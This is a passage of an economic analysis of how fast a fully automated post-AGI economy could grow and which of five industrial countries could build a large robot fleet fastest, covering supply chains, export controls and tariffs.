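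### Binder's results

The table gives doubling times in months, converted from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

| | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
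| Construction and delivery take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. If nothing is consumed, it would double every 9 to 14 months, which fits his summary of about a year, or well under two years with construction delays. At today's hours, with robots and computing included, he gets 15 months. That is close to the 17 months from Davidson and Hadshar's first calculation, although Binder counts far more of the economy.

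The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If buildings took two years instead, the doubling time in the middle column would still be only about 17 months, not counting the extra mining costs.

How much people choose to consume matters more. Binder says an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out construction delays, since halving the growth rate that includes them gives a doubling time of about 28 months. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces old equipment. Binder expects much more reinvestment once extra factories no longer need extra workers. He may well be right, but the tables can't show how much owners would save.

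### Starting from today's economy

The US economy would need a different mix of output to grow this fast. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up about 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction nearly 20%, compared with 5%. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to shift to that mix without letting consumption fall below today's level.

Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else needs it. The table shows how many years it takes after full automation for the output of electricity and other utilities to reach each multiple of today's level.

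| | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption fixed, today's working hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Consumption fixed, round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Half of output invested, round the clock, half-year delays | 4.3 | 6.6 | – |
| 30% of output invested, round the clock, one-year delays | 6.7 | over 10 | – |

Electricity expands the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. Machinery and metals start small and double within months. Electricity's first doubling takes the longest in every case, and by its third, the economy has nearly reached the mix of industries that grows fastest.

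Robots multiply much faster at first. In the round-the-clock case with no delays, the fleet grows from almost nothing to 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. Denain and Rivière's more ambitious estimates imply similar growth, with 10 million humanoids in use about three and a half years after a demand shock and 100 million after six. The agreement is encouraging but isn't a strong check, because the transition model has only 71 industries and treats gearboxes as ordinary machinery, so it could easily miss a shortage of one particular part. Binder also admits that the first robot factories would take some time to open.

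### What a large supply of cheap robots is worth

Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and he concludes that energy and raw materials would limit growth much more than robots would. He adds that the growth rate would not change significantly even if robots and chips cost ten times as much.

That claim is too strong. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, with round-the-clock operation, the tenfold cost increase lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. But costs below Binder's central estimate make hardly any difference. Even if robots and computing were free, the doubling time would fall by less than a month.

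Binder's central estimate is a $30,000 robot that runs almost nonstop and replaces about four full-time workers. The average humanoid already sells for slightly less than that, but one that works a third to half as fast as a person effectively costs two to three times its price. Once robots are as productive as people, further price cuts would add very little to long-run growth. China's low prices therefore matter mostly in the early years, when robots are scarce and each extra one can go straight to work in an existing factory.

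The value of starting with more can be calculated. If something doubles every T years, the time it takes to grow from N0 to N is

t = T × log2(N ÷ N0)

With a doubling time of 14 months, growing 16-fold takes four doublings, or 4 years and 8 months. A country that started twice as large would reach the same size 14 months sooner, and one that started ten times as large would reach it nearly four years sooner. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a similar example, in which total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of US GDP into an automated sector each year, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%.

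The formula only works for something that can reproduce itself, so N0 should measure the whole industrial base, including mines, mills, machine tools, power stations and transport. Chinese companies make about 95% of humanoids, but the number of humanoids can't serve as N0, because a hundred thousand of them on an empty island couldn't make even one more. Their number can grow much faster than the industrial base only while they are a tiny part of it. To get from today's 54,000 or so to 20 million in four years, the fleet would have to double every five or six months, using steel and electricity that the rest of the economy already produces.

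At that pace, a country that started with ten times as many robots as its rival would be about a year and a half ahead, provided it could keep expanding as fast as the rival. This lead would fade once both countries had enough robots to staff their factories. A country with twice as much heavy industry and electricity would stay one doubling ahead as long as both grew at the same rate.

Countries might not grow at the same rate. Binder repeated his calculation for 18 rich countries. Leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data have problems, the doubling time with free labour ranges from about a year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder said he couldn't find reliable data for China but would expect it to grow somewhat faster, because its production uses more labour. An economy that relies more on labour has less equipment to reproduce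 for each unit of output. But decades of heavy investment may have reduced this advantage in China, so Binder's expectation is weak evidence until somebody does the calculation.

### Could superintelligence make it five times faster?

Binder assumes that production methods stay the same and that AI is no smarter than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes neither assumption. He expects AI companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at everything, before the outside world has changed much.

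In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a possible next stage in which companies buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, including humanoids and mining and construction machines. At first, the companies also hire millions of people, many with no experience, to work under AI direction. In AI 2027, his group's scenario, the transformation takes about a year.

Kokotajlo reached that figure by taking the speed at which economies changed during the Second World War and guessing that superintelligent management would be about five times faster. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, who are already very good at it, then human managers don't seem to be close to any natural limit, and a superintelligence should be able to beat Musk by at least another factor of two. That would make it at least four times as fast as the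 other industrialists, which Kokotajlo rounds to "maybe" five.

The guess looks very demanding when applied to actual wartime figures. US fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. Five times faster would mean doubling every seven weeks. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, among the fastest times for a factory of that size. A fifth of that is 34 days, and concrete normally takes four weeks just to reach its rated strength.

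Kokotajlo's comparison with Musk is also weaker than it looks, since it relies on SpaceX, which is famous because it beat its rivals. At Tesla, Musk has had to ramp up Optimus slowly because nobody else makes its parts. A superintelligence could design those parts faster and with fewer mistakes, but it would still have to wait for machines to cut the metal. Twice the speed of the best human managers is much more plausible than five times the wartime rate.

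When the interviewer raised lobbying, regulation and slow adoption, Kokotajlo replied that wartime economies had faced the same obstacles, so his starting point already included them. But wartime governments could waive rules and order companies to change what they made. The comparison holds only if governments feel a similar urgency. He expects they will, because each would fear a rival with a much larger robot industry.

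Kokotajlo thinks growth could eventually become much faster still, because grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours. These examples show that physics allows such fast doubling, but they are poor evidence about the first generation of robot factories, because grass and algae don't have to make steel or computer chips.

### Tasks that machines can't do

All three estimates assume that machines can do essentially everything, at least eventually. The economists Jones and Tonetti explain why the exceptions could matter. In their model, tasks depend on one another, so the slowest ones, which they call "weak links", limit total output. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023, even though the machines already in use kept getting better.

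Binder again answers that freed workers could do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. That is just over four doublings, which would take about five years at 14 months each. He expects AI to have mastered the last tasks by then.

The answer holds as long as workers can move, but a laid-off accountant in Ohio can't easily fill a job at a mine in Chile. The result also depends heavily on how many tasks still need people. If one task in five did, output could grow only fivefold before labour ran short. Jones and Tonetti's history fits either view. Growth came mostly from automating more tasks, so automating nearly all of them within a few years should produce a huge burst of growth, but that burst would level off if the last few tasks were hard to automate.

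### Energy and materials

Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

An economy that ran on electricity instead would grow more slowly. At the costs that *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects for 2030, and with round-the-clock operation, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 17 months with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and batteries. The solar figure is too optimistic because it allows for only four hours of storage. A reader objected that this wasn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

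If the solar economy also faced the construction delays in the earlier table, and people consumed half of its output, it would take between three and four years to double. That growth would still be extraordinary, but people would have far more time to react than if output doubled every year.

Most minerals look less troublesome. Mining is a small part of the economy, so even large increases in its cost add little to total costs, and aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. For robots, the difficult material is dysprosium, a rare-earth metal that makes up 2 to 4% of the magnets used in hot motors. It comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar and is mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions, so getting five or ten times as much would mean mining far more of the others than anyone wants to buy.

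### Chip plants

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that chips would be the main constraint, because chip-making is complex and takes a long time to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for slow construction by starting more plants at once. But he hadn't looked into it in detail, and said his tables might obscure the problem by counting chip-making as part of a larger industry.

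The size of the problem depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes that one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 people, so replacing all of China's 123 million manufacturing workers would take about a million servers. His assumption rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. If replacing a worker took a thousand times as much computing, replacing them all would take nearly a billion servers, and Binder accepts that costs on that scale could seriously slow growth. He expects those costs to fall quickly, as the cost of running AI has so far. That expectation is the weakest part of his case, because spending more money can't always shorten the wait for a chip plant's most specialised machines.

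### Demand and regulation

Demand for goods shouldn't limit growth at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Growth beyond that would need other buyers, such as governments in an arms race.

Governments could also forbid robot factories. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any place that allowed them would become much richer than its neighbours. A podcast summary from Forethought likewise says that competition makes restraint unstable. The argument is convincing for countries such as the United States and China, which have most of the industries they would need. A small country that welcomed robots would still have to import chips and machine tools, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell.

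A four-year delay from regulation or slow adoption would matter for how long people have after AGI arrives, because the first doubling of electricity takes four years in Binder's model. Binder treats a delay of a few years as negligible because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is reasonable for forecasting the calendar year but not for estimating the time after AGI.

### Possible and likely

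*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

The criticism is fair, because Binder calculates how fast industry could grow if AI could do all the work and owners reinvested most of the proceeds, and an input-output table is not evidence that either will happen. He partly concedes this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

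But the bottleneck argument is also a claim about what is possible, and Binder's figures are good evidence against the longest delays people infer from it. The figures still allow a lag of roughly two to seven years before electricity output first doubles, and a much longer one if robots never learn to do the last few jobs.

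## Which country could build a large robot fleet fastest?

China could build a large robot fleet fastest, whether or not it kept trading with the United States and its allies. The United States could come closest to matching China's number of working robots, but only by importing many of them. Both judgements assume that every country can use equally good AI, so the comparison depends only on industry.

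### Five industrial countries compared

The figures for cars, electricity and workers are rounded and describe roughly 2024. The building times for Japan and South Korea are guesses.

| | China | United States | Japan | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot parts | widest range, and most of the world's magnets | weak in mechanical parts, strong in chips | best reducers and screws | batteries, motors, memory chips | precision screws and bearings |
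| Machine tools | largest maker, but imports the most precise | imports much of what it needs | leading maker of precise machines | mid-sized maker | leading maker of precise machines |
| Cars built a year | 31 million | 10.5 million | 8 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Electricity a year (terawatt-hours) | 10,000 | 4,400 | 1,000 | 600 | 500 |
| Change in electricity over ten years | up about 70% | up about 5% | down slightly | up slowly | down about a fifth |
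| Time to build a factory | 10–12 months | two years or more | perhaps one to two years | perhaps one to two years | two years or more |
| Manufacturing workers | 123 million | 12 million | 10 million | 4.5 million | 7.5 million |
| Advanced AI chips | US limits on purchases | designs most of them | can buy them | can buy them | can buy them |

China leads on most rows of the table, but some rows matter more than others. It builds more cars than the other four countries combined, but a converted car plant mainly provides assembly space, which is easier to find than gearboxes.

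Electricity would hardly limit a first fleet. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, Todd's figure of 3 cents an hour implies that a humanoid draws about 0.3 kilowatts. Ten million humanoids working 20 hours a day would then use about 22 terawatt-hours a year, not counting the data centres that run the AI. That is about 0.5% of US electricity supply and 4% of Germany's. A billion humanoids would use about as much as Japan, South Korea and Germany generate together, so China's fast-growing grid would matter more as fleets grew.

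Labour could limit production sooner in countries with smaller manufacturing workforces. Agility's targets for its RoboFab plant are about 500 staff and 10,000 robots a year. If other plants met those targets, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 500,000 people. That is less than half a percent of China's manufacturing workforce, but about 4% of America's and 11% of South Korea's.

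Parts matter most, and China's lead in them is less complete. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from a Berlin think tank that studies China, cites a Chinese ranking of how competitive each country is in motors, reducers, screws and sensors. Japan gets an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. American companies get an A for computing and for robot hands. But a supplier with a high grade may still be slow to increase production tenfold.

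China's cost advantage is clearer. According to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and even components labeled "Made in USA" rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials.

### What American robot makers need from China

Magnets are the hardest Chinese product to replace. China makes more than 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets (The Business Times, *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce*, 2026). It also had 91% of the world's capacity to refine the key rare earths in 2024 (Keen and Georges, *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026*, 2026), so a new magnet factory elsewhere might still depend on Chinese metal.

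A single large robot plant could use most of the magnets America now imports from China. CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi* (2026) says a humanoid needs about 4.5 kilograms of magnets, though the article promotes a rare-earth company that would benefit from a high figure. At that rate, the million Optimus robots a year that Tesla plans to build in Fremont would need 4,500 tonnes annually. In the first half of 2026, China shipped magnets to the United States at an annual rate of about 5,700 tonnes. Even if each robot needed only half as much, the Fremont plant would use about two-fifths of those shipments.

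The Business Times reports that alternative supply chains will probably take years to build, and Tom's Hardware's *Chipmakers still suffering from rare earth shortages, says report* (2026) says several years, if not decades. Mining is part of the problem, but a mining executive told Keen and Georges that the tightest points are processing, refining and qualification (the testing that customers do before they trust a new supplier). Robot makers could use motors without rare earths, but these are heavier for the same strength. The extra weight is tolerable in an arm bolted to a factory floor but is a bigger problem for a humanoid, which has to carry its own motors.

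Actuators, the powered joints, are easier to buy outside China but cost much more there. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that a set for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and an average of $58,000 from other countries, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). The research firm Gavekal Technologies says actuators typically make up 40 to 60% of a humanoid's hardware cost, according to KrASIA's *US robot curbs lay bare industry's dependence on Chinese parts*. These estimates imply that the hardware costs about $37,000 to $55,000 with Chinese actuators, and about $73,000 to $91,000 if only the actuators come from other countries. Replacing the Chinese batteries, sensors and motor controllers would presumably add more.

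Other estimates also suggest that China has a cost advantage. Sayan Mitra, a robotics professor at the University of Illinois, told CNN that replacing Chinese humanoids with American ones could cost ten times as much, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv. He was probably thinking of the small, cheap robots that laboratories buy. Morgan Stanley also thinks Tesla could reach Musk's target cost of $20,000 for Optimus, but only with cheap Chinese components.

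High prices would matter most while robots were much less productive than people. If wages were $30 an hour and upkeep $4 an hour, an $80,000 robot working two shifts a day at 30% of human productivity would take four years to pay for itself. One as productive as a person would take about nine months, so American factories would still want it despite the price. Getting enough parts would be harder. Michael Perry of the Houston start-up Persona AI told Nikkei Asia that suppliers of actuators, ball screws and batteries already lack capacity, even without a requirement to buy American.

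### What Chinese robot makers need from abroad

Chinese companies depend on foreign suppliers for some of the most precise parts. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK make 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. The most accurate grinding machines, which finish screw threads and gear teeth, also come largely from Japan and Europe. Reliance on Japanese reducers is a smaller worry, because Chinese reducer makers already compete on price.

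Losing access to grinding machines would hurt less at first than losing access to magnets. Every new robot needs magnets, but a grinding machine already in a Chinese factory would keep working for years after imports stopped if its owner could find spare parts. The ban would limit new factories, which could still matter a great deal in a boom, because reducer and screw makers would need to expand many times over.

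Chinese robots also depend on Nvidia, the American chip company. MERICS says UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and Agibot were among the first companies to receive Jetson Thor, a small Nvidia computer that goes inside a robot. Unitree also trains its robots with Nvidia's simulation software. *Sunny Cheung Testimony* (2025) lists foreign AI processors among the industry's structural weaknesses, along with high-end actuators and factory automation parts.

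SemiAnalysis, by contrast, says Unitree's G1 no longer contains any American components. Both accounts could be right if the basic robot has a Chinese computer but its developers still use American tools. Chinese firms such as Huawei and Horizon Robotics already make driving chips for cars, so robot makers have an alternative source of onboard computers. Robot makers that switched would have to rewrite software made for Nvidia's computers, and it might run worse for a while.

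The magnet estimate in the table follows the published forecasts. The other times are rough judgements.

| Product | Who supplies it | Effect of a cutoff | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | China, over 90% | stops most new motors once stocks run out | several years or more |
| Cheap actuators | mostly China | raises the cost of each robot sharply | one to three years |
| Precision ball screws | three German and Japanese firms, 90% | limits the most accurate Chinese robots | two to five years |
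| Onboard robot computers | mainly Nvidia | forces Chinese makers to change chips and software | one to two years |
| Precision grinding machines | mainly Japan and Europe | slows new Chinese parts factories | five years or more |

### Export controls since 2025

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong when a motor gets hot. Within weeks, Musk told investors that the rules had affected Tesla's Optimus robot and that Chinese officials wanted assurances that the company wouldn't use the magnets for military purposes, according to Neowin's *China export restrictions hit Elon Musk's Optimus robots*.

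The controls' effect on the number of robots built is hard to estimate. China's worldwide magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes in May 2025, 74% below a year earlier, but recovered to 5,952 tonnes by December. Tesla has also had trouble with hands and other parts, so Musk's remark doesn't show that more magnets would have kept Optimus on schedule. The effect on American buyers has lasted longer. Monthly shipments to the United States averaged 479 tonnes in the first half of 2026, compared with 586 in 2022–2024.

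That count leaves out magnets inside finished products, so an American company could avoid the shortage by importing whole motors or joints. China is now restricting some of these exports too. On 30 November 2026, its commerce ministry announced export licence requirements for some humanoids and wheeled robots, certain integrated joints, and software for legged robots, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026).

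The weight limit in the new rules affects full-sized robots more than small ones. It applies to robots weighing at least 80 kilograms with a battery or 65 without, according to NDTV Profit's *China To Restrict Robot Exports From December 29*, and Unitree's R1 weighs less than 30. A light robot isn't necessarily exempt, because the rules also set other thresholds, such as for speed and extreme temperatures. UBTech says the rules won't directly affect its business.

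These were the main controls at the start of December 2026:

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | in force |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls, from October 2025 | paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, from December 2024 | paused until 27 January 2027, with ordinary licences still required |
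| Chinese licences for some robots, joints and software | start on 29 December 2026 |
| US limits on advanced AI chips for China, from 2022 | in force, with new limits on remote access since November 2026 |

The pauses began after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in late 2025. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) lists what China suspended, which doesn't include the April licences. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the latest extension of the October pause. The truce also runs out on 10 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and the two governments are negotiating an extension.

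US chip controls have so far affected data centres more than robots. The November limits make it harder for Chinese firms to use Nvidia's best chips remotely, which could slow the training of robot software. MERICS says small robot computers such as Jetson haven't been a focus of the controls, but expects this could change as the computers become more powerful.

Both governments can therefore do more damage than they have so far. In March 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, warned in *The Robot Deficit* that China could use its hold on parts and minerals to deprive American start-ups of hardware. A start-up building ten robots might cope by bringing Chinese parts home in suitcases, as The Information reports Silicon Valley companies often do, but nobody could supply a large factory that way.

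### American policy on robots

So far, the United States has restricted foreign mobile robots but not fixed industrial arms. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves equipment with wireless or network connections, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. New models on the list can't get the approval they need for sale. The rule covers humanoids, quadrupeds and self-driving factory carts but exempts fixed industrial arms, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026).

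The government cites security as its reason. Officials fear that someone could use the robots to spy or take control of them remotely, according to Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026). Two researchers had found an apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog that let outsiders watch its owners. Commercial interests also played a part. American robot makers had lobbied for action for months, according to Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots*.

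The rule defines "foreign-produced" so broadly that it could include robots made in American factories. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and more than 65% of its component cost is American, rising to 75% in 2029. A robot with imported actuators fails if they make up 40% or more of that cost. The test counts the parts that go directly into the finished product, so an actuator made in Ohio with Chinese magnets could count as American. This gives companies a strong reason to make actuators in the United States, but much less reason to make magnets there.

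Companies can keep selling models that the FCC approved before the ban, and can issue certain software updates for them until at least January 2029, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). They can also apply for an exemption. The first two exemptions went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robot lawnmowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Both exemptions depend on plans to move production to America, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026).

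The Commerce Department opened a separate investigation into imports of industrial arms and machine tools in September 2025. On 28 October 2026 President Trump accepted its finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, but he imposed no new tariffs. Instead, he ordered talks with trading partners, with a report due around 26 April 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026) notes that this spares American manufacturers from new tariffs on equipment they mostly import.

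Other tariffs already apply to some machinery. Taft's *Trump Amends Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026) describes duties of 50% on many metal products and 25% on some goods made from them, with a temporary lower rate for certain fixed industrial machines. In June the government cut the rate on mobile equipment such as forklifts to 15% for countries with trade deals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Updates Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026). In November the government announced a further 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity.

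These measures don't amount to a national robotics strategy. Boston Dynamics has been lobbying for one, and a bipartisan bill would create a National Robotics Commission. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) mentions government loans for robot and machinery makers, and the president has raised the possibility of a new investment programme. Peter Cowhey, a former FCC official, told Nikkei Asia that the import curbs are "an incoherent policy of forcing import substitution", because nothing in them helps American suppliers replace Chinese ones.

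### How a tariff could shrink the fleet

A tariff helps local makers by raising the price of imports, but it also raises the price for every factory that buys robots. Suppose an arm costs $20,000 to build in China and, at SemiAnalysis' ratio, $44,000 in the United States. Before shipping and profit, a 20% tariff would raise the price of the Chinese arm to $24,000, so American factories would pay more and still buy it.

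The tariff would have to reach 120% before the American arm could compete, and every buyer would then pay $44,000 per arm. A factory with $440,000 to spend could buy 10 arms instead of 22. The actual drop in the number of arms would be smaller, because a tariff wouldn't raise the cost of programming and fitting them, which is often larger than the price of the arms themselves.

Protection could still work if it gave American makers time to cut their costs. At Todd's rate of a 20% cost reduction per doubling of production, American makers would have to increase production about twelvefold to close a 2.2-fold cost gap. Chinese makers would also have to stop improving in the meantime, which seems unlikely.

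Tariffs are easiest to justify if the robot boom comes late. If robots took ten years to become capable, gearbox and actuator factories built behind a tariff would be ready when orders jumped, but if they took only two, the tariff would mostly have kept useful machines out. A tariff on machine tools would be worse, because American companies need them to build the robot and parts factories.

The FCC's rule already has some of these drawbacks. Intel needed a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated carts in its American chip plants, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026). An American trade group found that 28 of 31 research papers that US universities led and that used humanoids or quadrupeds relied on Unitree robots. Laboratories can keep the approved models, but newer and better ones will be harder to get. Kevin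 O'Hanlon of the Global Electronics Association says companies hesitate to invest in American factories when the next president could undo the rules.

### Weak profits and state demand in China

More than 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, many are losing money in a price war, and the government's economic planners have warned of a bubble. Chinese writers call this kind of self-defeating competition "involution".

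Much of the demand also comes from the state. MERICS reports that some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects, and others offer discounts on humanoids. Private buyers have less reason to order because of the price. The Chinese brokerage Guotai Securities calculates that a humanoid makes commercial sense at about 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's pay, but MERICS estimates that the average industrial model costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. Even 160,000 yuan is too much for a robot that does half a worker's job, unless it works much longer hours.

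If subsidies ended before robots became useful, many of these companies would fail. That would hurt investors more than China's ability to make robots, provided other firms bought the factories and hired the engineers. Parts suppliers would still have customers in the car and drone industries. A long slump would be more damaging, because specialist screw and reducer makers might close or cancel their expansion.

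Price wars can damage foreign rivals too. SemiAnalysis gives the example of the camera company GoPro, which launched a drone for $1,099 in 2016, when DJI sold one for $999 with 50% more battery life and obstacle avoidance. GoPro later left the market, blaming thin margins. A Chinese robot bubble could likewise bankrupt American and European robot makers before it burst.

Foreign barriers have hurt Chinese humanoid makers little so far. About 78% of their robots go to Chinese customers, and Semafor reports that the ones in the United States are used almost entirely for research and entertainment. In a boom, China's factories could absorb production for years. At ten million humanoids a year, each doing the work of one and a half people, the robots would take about eight years to match the labor of China's 123 million manufacturing workers.

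Unemployment might limit Chinese demand for robots more than foreign barriers would. MERICS cites estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs, in a country with a limited welfare system and nearly 300 million migrant workers. The government has so far treated robots as an answer to the country's shrinking workforce. If layoffs led to protests, the government might slow the use of robots at home while still encouraging companies to make them.

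### Could the United States and its allies match China?

Together, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany look much more like China's equal. They build about 27 million cars a year, compared with China's 31 million, and generate about two-thirds as much electricity. They have fewer than a third as many manufacturing workers, but that matters less when the robots they build can replace workers. Between them, they also have the best reducers, screws, machine tools and AI chips.

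Some of the cooperation already exists inside companies. South Korea's Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, for example. Robotics Center (2026) argues that ground robots are a better prospect than drones for a supply chain without China, because South Korea and Japan already make many of the crucial parts. But some robot makers also have corporate ties to China. KUKA, one of Germany's best-known robot makers, belongs to the Chinese appliance company Midea and builds robots in Guangdong.

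The group's biggest weakness is its magnet supply. A Japanese official told Keen and Georges that Japan makes about 15% of the world's advanced rare-earth magnets and alloys, second only to China. Japan needs imported rare earths to make them, and in early 2026 China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. If Japan couldn't get the metals, the whole group would immediately lose its main alternative to Chinese magnets.

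American rules also discourage the group from sharing work. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the FCC's ban names no country, though most people understand it to be aimed at China. A humanoid made in Japan or Germany faces the same ban as one made in China, and Japanese gearboxes count against an American robot's domestic content. These rules protect American parts makers from competition with suppliers that American industry would need in a break with China.

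The trade talks due to report in April could fix this if they led to common rules that counted allied parts as domestic. The US-led Pax Silica initiative, which aims to make chip supply chains less dependent on China, could be a model. Governments would still need time to agree on who builds what, and each would want the factories at home. German and Japanese suppliers would also have to give up sales in China, the world's largest robot market.

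A well-organised group could probably catch up with China in quality and perhaps eventually in numbers. It would most likely trail for the first three to five years of a boom, because China could expand existing suppliers while the group was still building new ones.

### Making robots and having them at work

The country that makes the most robots may not have the most in use. Japan has long exported most of the industrial robots it makes, while China installs far more than its own companies sell. Chinese factories have five times as many industrial robots as American factories, according to Axios, and foreign companies built many of the robots in China.

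In a boom with open trade, many Chinese robots would probably go to rich countries. At the wages and upkeep assumed earlier, a robot as productive as a person would save $26 an hour in the United States and $4 an hour in a Chinese factory where workers cost $8 an hour. An American buyer could therefore pay over six times as much for it. A robot half as productive as a person would save $11 an hour in the United States and nothing in the Chinese factory.

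American import limits and Chinese export licences both make it harder for the US to buy Chinese robots. The US ban hardly reduces how many robots China can make, but it would leave more of them in Chinese factories. Buying Chinese robots is the fastest way for the US to build a larger fleet, though it would have to accept the security risk and depend on China for spare parts.

### The ranking

In the table, a trade break means that China stops trading robots, parts, machinery and chips with the other four countries, which keep trading with one another. It covers roughly the first five years after robots can do most manual work.

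| Place | Most robots made, open trade | Most robots at work, open trade | Most robots made and at work, trade break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | China | China | China |
| 2 | Japan | United States | United States |
| 3 | United States | Japan | Japan |
| 4 and 5 | Germany and South Korea, too close to call | Germany and South Korea, too close to call | Germany and South Korea, too close to call |

China's first place is fairly safe in all three columns. It is most likely to lose the middle one, because high wages could lead the United States to import robots quickly if both governments allowed it. Japan ranks above the United States in production because it already makes large numbers of robot arms and their parts. If Tesla made anywhere near a million humanoids a year, the United States would move ahead of Japan.

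In a trade break, the United States moves ahead of Japan because it has more money, energy and factory space, and could buy Japanese parts. This assumes Japan would send its scarce gearboxes to America instead of using them at home. If each country had to build robots without any imports, Japan would probably make more than the United States at first, until it ran short of magnets.

A break would slow China too, because its parts makers would lose access to the best grinding machines just when they needed to expand. But they could run their existing machines for longer hours and accept less precise parts for simple jobs such as moving boxes. Robot makers in the other four countries could stretch a small supply of magnets only by building fewer humanoids and more fixed arms with heavier motors.

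## Could a lead in AI make up for a smaller industrial base?

The United States could make up for its smaller industrial base if its AI were much better than China's for about two years, but a lead of a few months would probably be too short. The ranking of countries by robot fleet assumed that they could all use equally good AI. If they can't, the United States might reach AGI first and still fall behind in physical output. Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discussed this possibility in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode from January 2026.

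Which country gains most from AI may depend on how AI improves. Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to happen first in the United States, and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the explosion also needed better chip designs, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share in the gains. A slower explosion that had to wait for new chip factories would suit China better.

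### How large is the AI gap?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The estimate relies on an index that combines scores on many tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The index covers only released models, so it excludes systems that companies still use only internally, and it doesn't measure how well an AI could control a robot or run a factory.

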